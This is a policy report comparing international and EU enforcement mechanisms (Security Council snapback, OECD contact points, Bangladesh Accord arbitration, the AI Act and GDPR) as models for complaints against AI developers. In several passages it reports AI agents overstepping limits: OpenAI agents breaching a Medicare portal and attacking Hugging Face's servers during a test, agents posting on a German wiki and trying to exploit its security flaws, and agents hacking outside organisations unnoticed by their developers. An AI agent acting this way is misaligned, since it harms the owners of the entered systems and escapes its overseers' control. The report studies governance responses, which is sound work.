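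Iran could not block either vote. But the Board has few ways to penalise a country, so the case then depended on the Security Council. A binding Council decision needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. When the Board previously reported Iran, in February 2006, Russia and China voted for the referral. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2026 Russia and China joined Iran in condemning the referral, and the association considers Council action unlikely.

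Iran had a serious defence on access to the bombed sites, which its ambassador told the Board was "materially impossible" to provide safely. That may excuse some of its conduct after June 2025, but not the earlier failures that led to the original finding. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) also reports that Iran had kept inspectors out of unattacked sites other than the Bushehr power plant.

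The veto would be an even bigger obstacle for AI, because the United States and China are both permanent members. If an AI treaty sent findings to the Security Council for enforcement, either government could veto action against its own developers.

### The snapback clause

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which also lifted earlier UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be sure the sanctions would return if Iran cheated, even if Russia or China objected.

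Sievers and Daws (2021), in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security*, explain the clause that made this possible, known as snapback. It worked as follows:

1. A participant in the deal told the Council that it believed another party had committed "significant non-performance".
2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If no member proposed such a resolution within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so.
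4. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned automatically after the thirtieth day.

Normally Russia could protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions. Under snapback, the Security Council voted on a resolution to continue sanctions relief, so any one permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. The sanctions would also return if the resolution failed to get nine votes or if the Council did not vote, so delay did not help Iran.

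Russia and China accepted this, and all 15 Security Council members voted for the resolution (UN Security Council, 2015). The clause's limits probably made it tolerable. Only participants in the deal could use it, returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to existing contracts, and the whole resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025 if nobody had triggered snapback by then.

The clause went further than the WTO's rule because no panel had to find a violation first. A state using snapback only had to say it believed one had occurred. The deal did provide for earlier talks and an opinion from a three-member board, but the opinion was not binding.

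### Who had the right to use it

The first attempt to use snapback failed over whether the United States still had standing to do so. President Trump had withdrawn the country from the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 his government tried to trigger it, arguing that resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to act on the notification. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost everyone else ignored the announcement.

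Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, made their own notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine against and two abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

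Russia and China say that none of this had legal effect. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports the case they made at a meeting in March 2026. Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback because they had broken the deal themselves, and both governments blamed the American withdrawal for the crisis. In their view, the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025.

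The Europeans have the better argument, though it is not conclusive. The main objection to the American attempt was that the United States had left the deal, and the Europeans never did. But in 2023 they kept some of their own sanctions that the deal would have ended, saying that Iran's violations justified it. Resolution 2231 did not give anyone the power to decide whether a participant loses its standing through such conduct, and no court has ruled on the question.

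### Sanctions without anyone to monitor them

Since snapback, Russia and China have concentrated on the bodies meant to monitor the sanctions. One is a Council committee that had been dormant since the 2015 deal. Such committees work by positive consensus, though Sievers and Daws mention that a few have sometimes used a form of reverse consensus to avoid paralysis. The Iran committee has not reached that stage. It had no chair in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

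The committee also needs a panel of experts to investigate violations. Russia and China rejected the eight people the UN Secretariat proposed for it in April. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported that on 17 September the two countries vetoed an American resolution, which had 11 votes in favour, to extend the panel's mandate for another year. France, Germany, Britain and the United States may set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as governments did for North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024.

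The Council can still discuss Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In March and October 2026 it voted 11 to two to hold meetings that Russia and China opposed. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, but in practice each government decides whether to apply them. Russia and China, Iran's two most powerful supporters, do not recognise them.

Snapback therefore stopped any country from vetoing the return of the sanctions, but a veto could still block the work needed to enforce them. An AI treaty with automatic penalties would need a neutral body to decide whether a complainant had used the procedure properly, and monitors whose appointment and funding did not depend on the respondent's allies. The WTO has a similar weakness in how it appoints appeal judges.

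The inspectors have less access than they had before the June 2025 finding, though much of that is because of the bombing. Iran has since used access to bargain. It cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections after the Board passed another critical resolution in November 2025 (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A year later it told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and the IAEA still cannot verify how much of it remains.

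## OECD contact points and the Bangladesh Accord: complaints made directly against companies

Under the arms control treaties, only governments can request an inspection, and they can only accuse other governments. Two systems for business conduct let people outside government complain directly about a company. The larger one belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The system's findings have no legal force, but the company cannot veto them. The other, the Bangladesh Accord, began in 2013, when clothing brands signed a contract that let trade unions take them to binding arbitration over factory safety in Bangladesh. Mining companies can appear before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, but outsiders they harm cannot sue them there.

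### How a complaint to a contact point works

Governments adopted the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976 as recommendations to companies on subjects such as human rights, the environment, consumer protection and tax. Each country that follows the Guidelines must run an office called a National Contact Point. There are now 52, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), and they have handled complaints since 2000.

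Any interested person or organisation, from any country, can complain to the contact point of a country where the company operates or is based. The procedure has five steps:

1. If the case involves several member countries, their contact points agree on which one will lead.
2. The lead contact point makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination.
3. If it accepts the case, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation.
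4. It publishes a final statement, which may recommend changes or say whether the company followed the Guidelines.
5. It checks later whether the company has done what it agreed to do or what the contact point recommended.

The company can refuse mediation, withhold its records and ignore the contact point's recommendations. The contact point cannot fine it or award compensation. A complainant also cannot get a judgment from the OECD committee that oversees the Guidelines. Human Rights Watch (2010) quotes the rule that the committee "shall not reach conclusions on the conduct of individual enterprises".

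### What happened to the complaints

Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58 in 2020. Individuals filed 71% of them. The outcome figures cover the 56 cases that contact points closed during the year, many of which began years earlier. Where the OECD gives percentages, the table converts them into numbers of cases.

| Cases closed in 2025 | Number |
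|---|---|
| All closed cases | 56 |
| Refused after the initial assessment | 26 |
| Accepted | 30 |
| Accepted, and the company took part in mediation | 12 |
| Accepted, and the two sides reached an agreement | 7 |
| Accepted, but ended without an agreement | 23 |
| No agreement, mainly because the company declined mediation | 9 |
| No agreement, and the contact point found a breach | 7 |

The acceptance rate was therefore 54%. The OECD's agreement rate of 25% covers only mediated cases, three of which ended in agreement. The parties evidently reached the other four agreements without mediation. All seven agreements make up 23% of accepted cases and about 13% of closed cases.

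The share of mediated cases that ended in agreement fell from 73% in 2023 to 57% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Few cases are mediated each year, so one or two can change the rate a lot. The rate may also have fallen because reluctant companies are now more likely to take part. A company's refusal to engage was the main obstacle in 64% of the cases that ended without agreement in 2023, compared with 39% in 2025.

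Experienced complainants are more likely to have their cases accepted. Contact points accepted 86% of the closed cases from campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations, 63% of those from trade unions, and only 39% of those from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals may struggle to build a viable case or may not understand what contact points can do. Contact points have also asked for help with complaints that people generate with AI.

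Accepted cases took an average of 29 months, about twice the recommended time. Contact points average fewer than two full-time staff, and the smallest has a tenth of a full-time post.

### Contact points that find breaches, and the American one that does not

Only some contact points say whether a company has broken the Guidelines. Seven did so between 2023 and 2025. All seven findings in 2025 went against the company, but contact points tend to make findings when a company has refused to engage or talks have failed, so these results are weak evidence about complaints in general.

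One of the seven concerned Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer. Two French members of parliament complained about its working conditions and environmental effects, among other issues. Mediation failed, and in September 2025 the French contact point found that Shein had not followed several parts of the Guidelines. Shein disputed the analysis but could not stop the contact point from publishing it.

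The US contact point, part of the State Department, has traditionally offered mediation and recommendations without deciding whether the company broke the Guidelines. The U.S. National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2024), on a complaint against Strategos Group over events in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, opens by describing the Guidelines as voluntary and non-binding. In 2024 the State Department promised the office an advisory body, new confidentiality rules and a policy on reprisals against complainants, according to Global NAPs' *USA*, but none of these changes would require it to decide whether companies broke the Guidelines.

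The office was still operating in 2025, with two to three staff. It had received 16% of all complaints over the previous three years, more than any other contact point.

The contact point in the company's home country usually leads the handling of a complaint. It led 67% of the cases closed in 2025 in which the company was based in one member country and the problem arose in another. An Australian complaint against OpenAI would therefore probably go to the US contact point, where the complainant could hope for mediation but not for a finding of breach.

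A complainant might get around this by filing in a country where the developer has a subsidiary, such as Ireland for OpenAI, though the contact points could still agree to let the US one lead. China has no contact point because it has not adopted the Guidelines. The Shein case shows that a company based outside the system can still face a complaint in a member country where it operates, so a Chinese AI developer with customers in France could too.

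### The complaint against Uber

In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based transport workers complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber, an American company with its international headquarters in Amsterdam. The alliance said that Uber had not properly checked the risks to the health, earnings and hours of drivers around the world, or monitored how the COVID-19 pandemic affected them. It also objected to how Uber blocked drivers from the app or deactivated their accounts.

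The contact point accepted the case and offered mediation, but the two sides could not agree on its terms. The contact point then examined the complaint and published a final statement on 21 May 2025, more than four years after the alliance filed it.

The contact point found that Uber had breached the Guidelines. Uber had not done enough to address the risk that drivers earned less than a living wage. Its deactivation practices were not transparent enough and gave drivers no effective way to complain, which was a particular concern because algorithms helped make the decisions and drivers alleged racial bias. Uber had also not sufficiently involved drivers or their representatives in decisions that affected them. The contact point recommended, among other things, that Uber work towards paying a living wage, and planned to check on progress a year later.

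These findings were mostly about Uber's procedures, which a contact point can assess from policies and from what drivers say. Facts that only the company knows are much harder to establish. In 2013 Privacy International, a British campaign group, and several partners complained that the government of Bahrain had used spyware from the company Gamma International against activists. The British contact point criticised Gamma's lack of a human rights policy and its poor due diligence, but it lacked the evidence to find that Gamma had supplied Bahrain.

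A complaint about the Medicare portal would probably proceed the same way. A contact point could decide whether twelve weeks was too long to wait before warning Australia, but it would have to rely on OpenAI's account of much of what the agent had done.

### After the final statement

Contact points often fail to follow up after a case ends. Sixteen cases that ended in 2024 had plans for a follow-up, but contact points reported following up on recommendations in only six cases in 2025. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of the six and none in another two. In the last two, the contact point recorded each side's view without reaching a conclusion.

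A contact point's finding may help settle a dispute years later. In 2022 the British contact point found that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar as sustainable, had readmitted a Thai producer without properly examining alleged human rights violations in Cambodia. The contact point followed up in September 2024. Bonsucro and the complainants resumed talks on their own in January 2025 and reached an agreement on the underlying issues. The finding may have given Bonsucro a reason to talk, although the three-year gap makes it hard to be sure.

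Governments can also attach consequences to a company's behaviour in a case. In 2015, Canada's contact point said that China Gold, a mining company based in Vancouver, had refused to engage with a complaint about its mine in Tibet, and that this would count against the company if it sought government help abroad. But only 17% of contact points report companies' involvement in complaints to the officials who decide on export credits and similar support. A well-funded AI developer might not need an export credit, though it would probably care about government contracts.

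OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that helps people bring complaints, sees the voluntary standards as the main weakness. Its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* says that many complaints have changed business practices or contributed to a remedy, but that the contact points' performance varies between countries and victims need binding regulation.

### What the OECD has added on AI

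In 2023 governments revised the Guidelines to recommend due diligence on how companies develop, sell, license and use technology, including how they gather and use data. This made it easier to bring a complaint about an AI model itself, not only about a company's treatment of its workers or customers. The revision also introduced compulsory peer reviews of contact points.

In 2026 the OECD published separate guidance on due diligence for companies that develop or use AI. The Australian contact point (AusNCP), in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, calls it the most comprehensive guidance on managing AI risks. OECD Watch praised its emphasis on consulting the people affected, but criticised it for giving too few examples of the harm AI can do and overlooking the danger of repressive governments misusing AI. The guidance is voluntary. It would help complainants mainly because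 a contact point would no longer have to work out from general principles what a responsible AI company should do.

There appears to be no public complaint to a contact point against a frontier AI developer yet, though contact points do not announce every case. In 2025 they received 13 complaints about the information and communication sector, which includes AI and social media companies. The sector's share of all complaints was nearly double its usual level.

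### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within three weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, agreed on the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The brands promised to make their suppliers repair unsafe factories by fixed deadlines, and to negotiate commercial terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs. By 2016, the Accord had over 200 signatories and covered more than 1,600 factories and two million workers.

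Under Article 5, a complaint that a brand had broken its promises went first to a Steering Committee of three brand representatives, three union representatives and a chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to "a final and binding arbitration process". Article 5 also provided that courts in the losing company's own country could enforce an award.

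By signing the Accord, each brand consented in advance to cases the unions might bring against it. This was much like a state's acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, except that it rested on a contract between private parties. The unions did not need a government to take up their claims and did not have to prove that any government had supervised the brands badly.

### The two arbitrations

In 2016 the unions IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague that administers arbitrations. The unions accused both brands of failing to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and to make the repairs affordable. They asked the tribunal to order the brands to set aside money for repairs and to pay workers extra for working in dangerous conditions.

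The Steering Committee had already considered the complaints. In one, according to the minutes, the three union representatives found that the charge had merit and the three brand representatives found that it did not. The committee also failed to reach a majority in the other. The brands argued that Article 5 allowed an appeal only against a decision, so the unions could not go to arbitration without one.

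The tribunal rejected this argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). It pointed out that Article 5 did not specify what a decision had to contain, and that the 21-day deadline left little room for an elaborate procedure. The arbitration could proceed because the committee had investigated both complaints, agreed on some points and recorded in writing that it could not agree on the rest.

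If the brands had won this point, their three representatives could have blocked a case by voting together against it, even though no veto was written into the clause. A contract for AI complaints should therefore specify that a case goes to arbitration if the vote is tied or if no vote is held by the deadline.

The clause had other gaps. The brands said its defects might make it unworkable, but they agreed to arbitrate these two disputes under standard rules written by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. If the brands had been less cooperative, the unions might have spent years in national courts trying to get a tribunal appointed. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2021) examines how the parties and the tribunal dealt with the clause's silence on important matters. Levine was the tribunal's secretary.

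The tribunal also compromised between the unions, which wanted openness, and the brands, which wanted confidentiality. It allowed basic information and edited documents to be public but kept the brands' names secret, because the Accord protected information linking particular brands to particular factories. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017) explains that hearings would also be private. The brands thus avoided the bad publicity that is almost the only sanction available to an OECD contact point.

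### Documents, settlements and money

Unlike a contact point, the tribunal could order the parties to produce documents. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) shows how closely the settlements followed those orders:

| Date | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Unions file on 8 July | Unions file on 11 October |
| 4 September 2017 | Tribunal accepts the claims | Same ruling |
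| 7 November 2017 | Tribunal orders both sides to produce documents | Same order |
| 22 November 2017 | Tribunal makes a further order on documents | Same order |
| 23 November 2017 | Parties suspend the case for talks | Case continues |
| 15 December 2017 | Parties announce a settlement | Case continues |
| 10 January 2018 | Case suspended | Tribunal makes another order on documents |
| 18 January 2018 | Case suspended | Parties announce a settlement, two months before the hearing |
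| 17 July 2018 | Tribunal closes the case | Tribunal closes the case |

The timing suggests that the brands preferred to pay rather than disclose more, but the parties have not said why they settled. The approaching hearing and the legal costs would also have been good reasons to settle. The initial deposits alone came to €300,000 for the two cases, and the unions paid half.

The settlements included more than $2.3 million for factory repairs, according to *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018), a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Independent. The unions had announced $2.3 million for the second case alone, including $300,000 for a fund to support workers. The terms of the first settlement remained confidential, so the total may have been higher. The tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord.

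### Would a court have enforced an award?

Because both cases settled, no court had to enforce an award. The unions would have relied on the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards from abroad. A court can refuse only for a few reasons, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, an unfair hearing or a conflict with the country's public policy. It cannot refuse on the ground that the arbitrators got the facts wrong. If a brand did not pay, the court could order its assets seized.

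A losing brand's one promising argument against enforcement might have been that the dispute was not commercial. The convention lets countries limit enforcement to commercial disputes, and some, including the United States, have done so. The tribunal had said that these cases were neither traditional commercial arbitration nor a typical labour dispute. Under the 2019 Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, the parties avoid this problem by agreeing in advance to treat their dispute as commercial. A contract with an AI developer should include the same provision.

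This kind of enforcement would suit complaints about AI better than trade retaliation. A small country, or a company such as Hugging Face, could ask an American court to enforce an award against OpenAI and collect from OpenAI directly. It would not need to threaten American exports, and there would be no vote for the US government to block.

### Why the brands signed

Before the Rana Plaza collapse, unions and campaigners had asked for a binding safety agreement, but only two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had agreed to one. Afterwards, petitions and news reports linked well-known labels to the dead workers. H&M, one of the largest buyers of Bangladeshi clothes, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and many European brands followed within days.

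Walmart and Gap refused to sign the Accord. Gap objected to the legal liability it might create in the United States. The two companies helped set up a separate factory inspection programme that did not let unions take them to arbitration. Most frontier AI developers are also American, and their lawyers would probably raise the same objection about liability.

The agreements that replaced the Accord kept binding arbitration. The version that took effect in 2018 filled most of the gaps in the arbitration clause, naming The Hague as the legal seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator. In 2020, a council that included factory owners took over the inspections in Bangladesh. Brands and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021 that allowed them to extend the programme to other countries, and they chose Pakistan first. Many companies renewed the contract even though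 unions had already brought two cases against brands under it.

### Can anyone enforce the developers' pledges?

AI developers have made many public promises about safety. The most prominent recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

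The one-page text commits each company to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to test them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' commitment to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a promise that closely matches the Medicare incident.

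Australia could do very little with that promise. The accord is voluntary and not a contract with potential victims. It has no deadlines, complaints procedure or tribunal. Each company can choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text does not specify a common way of testing. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and the accord does leave companies to police themselves. It also says that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

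An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a pre-release review of the most capable models, but PPC Land reports that the review is also voluntary. Outsiders can usually rely even less on a developer's own safety policy, because the developer can rewrite it.

A false claim about safety may be easier to challenge than a broken promise. In 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed an activist, Marc Kasky, to sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the next year by paying $1.5 million to a labour monitoring group. A developer that falsely said an outside auditor had checked its controls might face a similar suit in California, where several of the largest developers are based.

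But California voters changed the law in 2004, and private claimants must now show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. If an agent entered someone's server, the victim would find it hard to trace the loss to a misleading statement about audits. Investors or customers who relied on the statement would have a better chance. Public authorities can also act. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

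The White House accord might help a complainant more at an OECD contact point, which does not require a binding promise. The complainant could argue that preventing unintended hacking is part of reasonable due diligence, since the largest American developers have said they will do it.

Developers could make such a promise enforceable by borrowing from the Bangladesh Accord. They might promise to warn a victim within 72 hours and to preserve the agent's records, and accept arbitration if they failed to do either. But they would struggle to sign agreements with victims beforehand, because nobody knows in advance whose computers an agent will enter. Many investment treaties avoid this problem by having states make a standing offer to arbitrate with any foreign investor covered by the treaty, which the investor accepts by filing a claim. An AI developer could make the same offer to anyone whose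 systems its agents enter without permission.

Developers would need a reason to commit to arbitration. Brands signed the Bangladesh Accord after more than a thousand deaths, under pressure from shoppers who could easily buy their clothes elsewhere. By contrast, the Medicare breach exposed aggregate statistics. The 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified of incidents might have some influence if they acted together, especially those that pay for its products. Governments are also large customers, and could agree to buy AI services only from developers that accept arbitration.

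## The European Union: complaints that end in binding decisions

The European Union can issue a binding decision against an AI developer without the consent of the developer or its home state, because EU law applies to companies that do business in the EU, wherever they are based. Two EU laws matter most for these complaints. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI models and products, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. National authorities enforce it, and when they disagree with each other about a company, they settle the matter by majority vote.

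### Who can complain to the AI Office

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has three channels for reports. It launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*) and added two complaint channels around the time its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

| | General complaint tool | Downstream channel | Whistleblower tool |
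|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any person or organisation | Companies whose AI products contain another company's general-purpose model | People with a professional link to the company, such as employees, contractors and shareholders |
| Against whom | Companies that provide or use AI systems under the AI Office's sole supervision | The company that provides the model | Providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems the AI Office supervises |
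| Anonymous | No | No | Yes |
| What the complainant hears | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit | The same, plus a chance to comment before the Commission closes any formal proceedings the complaint started | Progress updates and questions through a secure inbox |
| Right to a decision | No | No | No |

The general tool mainly covers products that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI features inside very large online platforms and search engines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can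 use the tool to complain about those that fall within the AI Office's remit.

The European Commission's page for the tool, however, excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These are the duties that matter most when an agent breaks into someone's computers. Only downstream providers can file formal complaints about them, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Hugging Face might qualify if it sold Europeans a product built on an OpenAI model, but being attacked by OpenAI's agents would not be enough by itself.

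Other victims can still write to the Commission or ask a national regulator for help. Under the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the AI Office can investigate on its own initiative or at the request of a national market surveillance authority.

The AI Act gives complainants no right to a decision, which is a serious weakness. No government can veto a finding against a developer, but the Commission can leave a complaint unanswered. In EU competition cases, a complainant can insist on a formal rejection and challenge it in court. Under the AI Act's procedure, a downstream provider can only comment before the Commission closes a case, and only if the Commission had opened formal proceedings.

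A downstream provider also takes a commercial risk by complaining about a supplier it depends on. PPC Land points out that the supplier can access the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing the case. Whistleblowers are better protected. They can remain anonymous, and Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* reports that EU law protects them against retaliation by their employers from 2 August 2026.

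### What the Commission can do to a developer

A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office may then use its powers but does not have to.

The AI Office usually starts by demanding documents. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the evaluators' access can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that host it, and every level of access the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. An investigator with these powers would depend much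 less on the developer's account than Australia did after the Medicare breach.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the EU market before formal proceedings begin, based only on an initial finding that the developer broke the Act.

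Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaks the rules for general-purpose models, ignores an information request, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out measures under Article 93. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

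The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Member governments do not vote on the decision. The victim gets none of the money and would have to sue separately for compensation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had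 not published summaries of their training data.

The Commission was also examining an incident inside the EU. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents and found that some had tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but did not specify when it arrived.

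*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

On 6 November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She described investigations as a possible next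 step, so the "investigation" that Euronews reported was probably still a preliminary inquiry. The Commission had not announced a breach or a fine.

A reporting duty is of limited use if a developer does not notice what its agents have done. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of it.

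Staffing may also slow the AI Office down. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people across the whole office work on AI safety. These employees have to supervise dozens of companies, some of which release new models every few months.

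### Whether the Act covers testing before release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and pre-release tests are generally outside the Act.

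A Commission official partly disagrees. Punto Informatico quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

This policy is sensible, since a test is no longer contained once the agent is inside another company's servers. But the text of the exemption gives the policy little support, because the exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model. The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

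The Commission has a better argument about models that developers later released. Its 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so the duty to manage risks could cover tests done before release. This argument would be much harder to apply to a model that never went on sale. The Medicare breach would probably fall outside the Act even on the Commission's reading, because it affected an Australian server.

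### How data protection authorities settle disagreements

The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. Anyone who believes a company has misused their personal data can complain to the data protection authority where they live, work or where the alleged misuse occurred. The authority must report on the progress and outcome of the complaint. The complainant can go to court if they hear nothing for three months or want to challenge the authority's decision.

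If the company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main EU office takes the lead. For many American technology companies this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The other authorities concerned can challenge its conclusions under Articles 60 and 65:

1. The lead authority sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object.
2. If it accepts an objection, it sends a revised draft, and they have two weeks to object again.
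3. If it rejects an objection, it refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where each national authority has a seat.
4. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the case is complex. If only the 27 EU authorities vote, this means 18 votes.
5. If it misses that deadline, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The chair's vote breaks a tie.
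6. The lead authority then has one month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

The lead authority has one vote and no veto. Deadlock is also unlikely because the required majority falls after two months, so a minority that could block a decision before then no longer can. An international body for AI could copy this rule to avoid both the veto under GATT and the near-automatic adoption of rulings at the WTO.

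The procedure has a gap at the beginning, because the Board can settle a dispute over a draft only after the lead authority has written one and another authority has objected to it. A complainant cannot refer the dispute to the Board.

### The WhatsApp decision

Meta's messaging service WhatsApp has its main EU office in Ireland. After complaints from users and non-users, the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people enough about how it used their data.

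| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2018 | The Irish authority opens its inquiry |
| 24 December 2020 | It sends the other authorities a draft proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million |
| Early 2021 | Eight authorities object |
| 3 June 2021 | The Irish authority refers the dispute to the Board |
| 28 July 2021 | The Board adopts its binding decision |
| 20 August 2021 | The Irish authority fines WhatsApp €225 million |
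| 7 December 2022 | The EU's General Court refuses to hear WhatsApp's challenge to the Board's decision |
| 10 February 2026 | The Court of Justice overturns that refusal and sends the case back |

The Board found breaches that were missing from the Irish draft. It also told the Irish authority to take account of the whole corporate group's turnover and to raise the fine. One breach the Board added, of the GDPR's general transparency principle, accounted for €90 million of the €225 million fine. WhatsApp also had to change its practices within three months instead of six.

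The Board needed only eight weeks, but the Irish authority had spent two years preparing its draft and five more months trying to resolve the objections.

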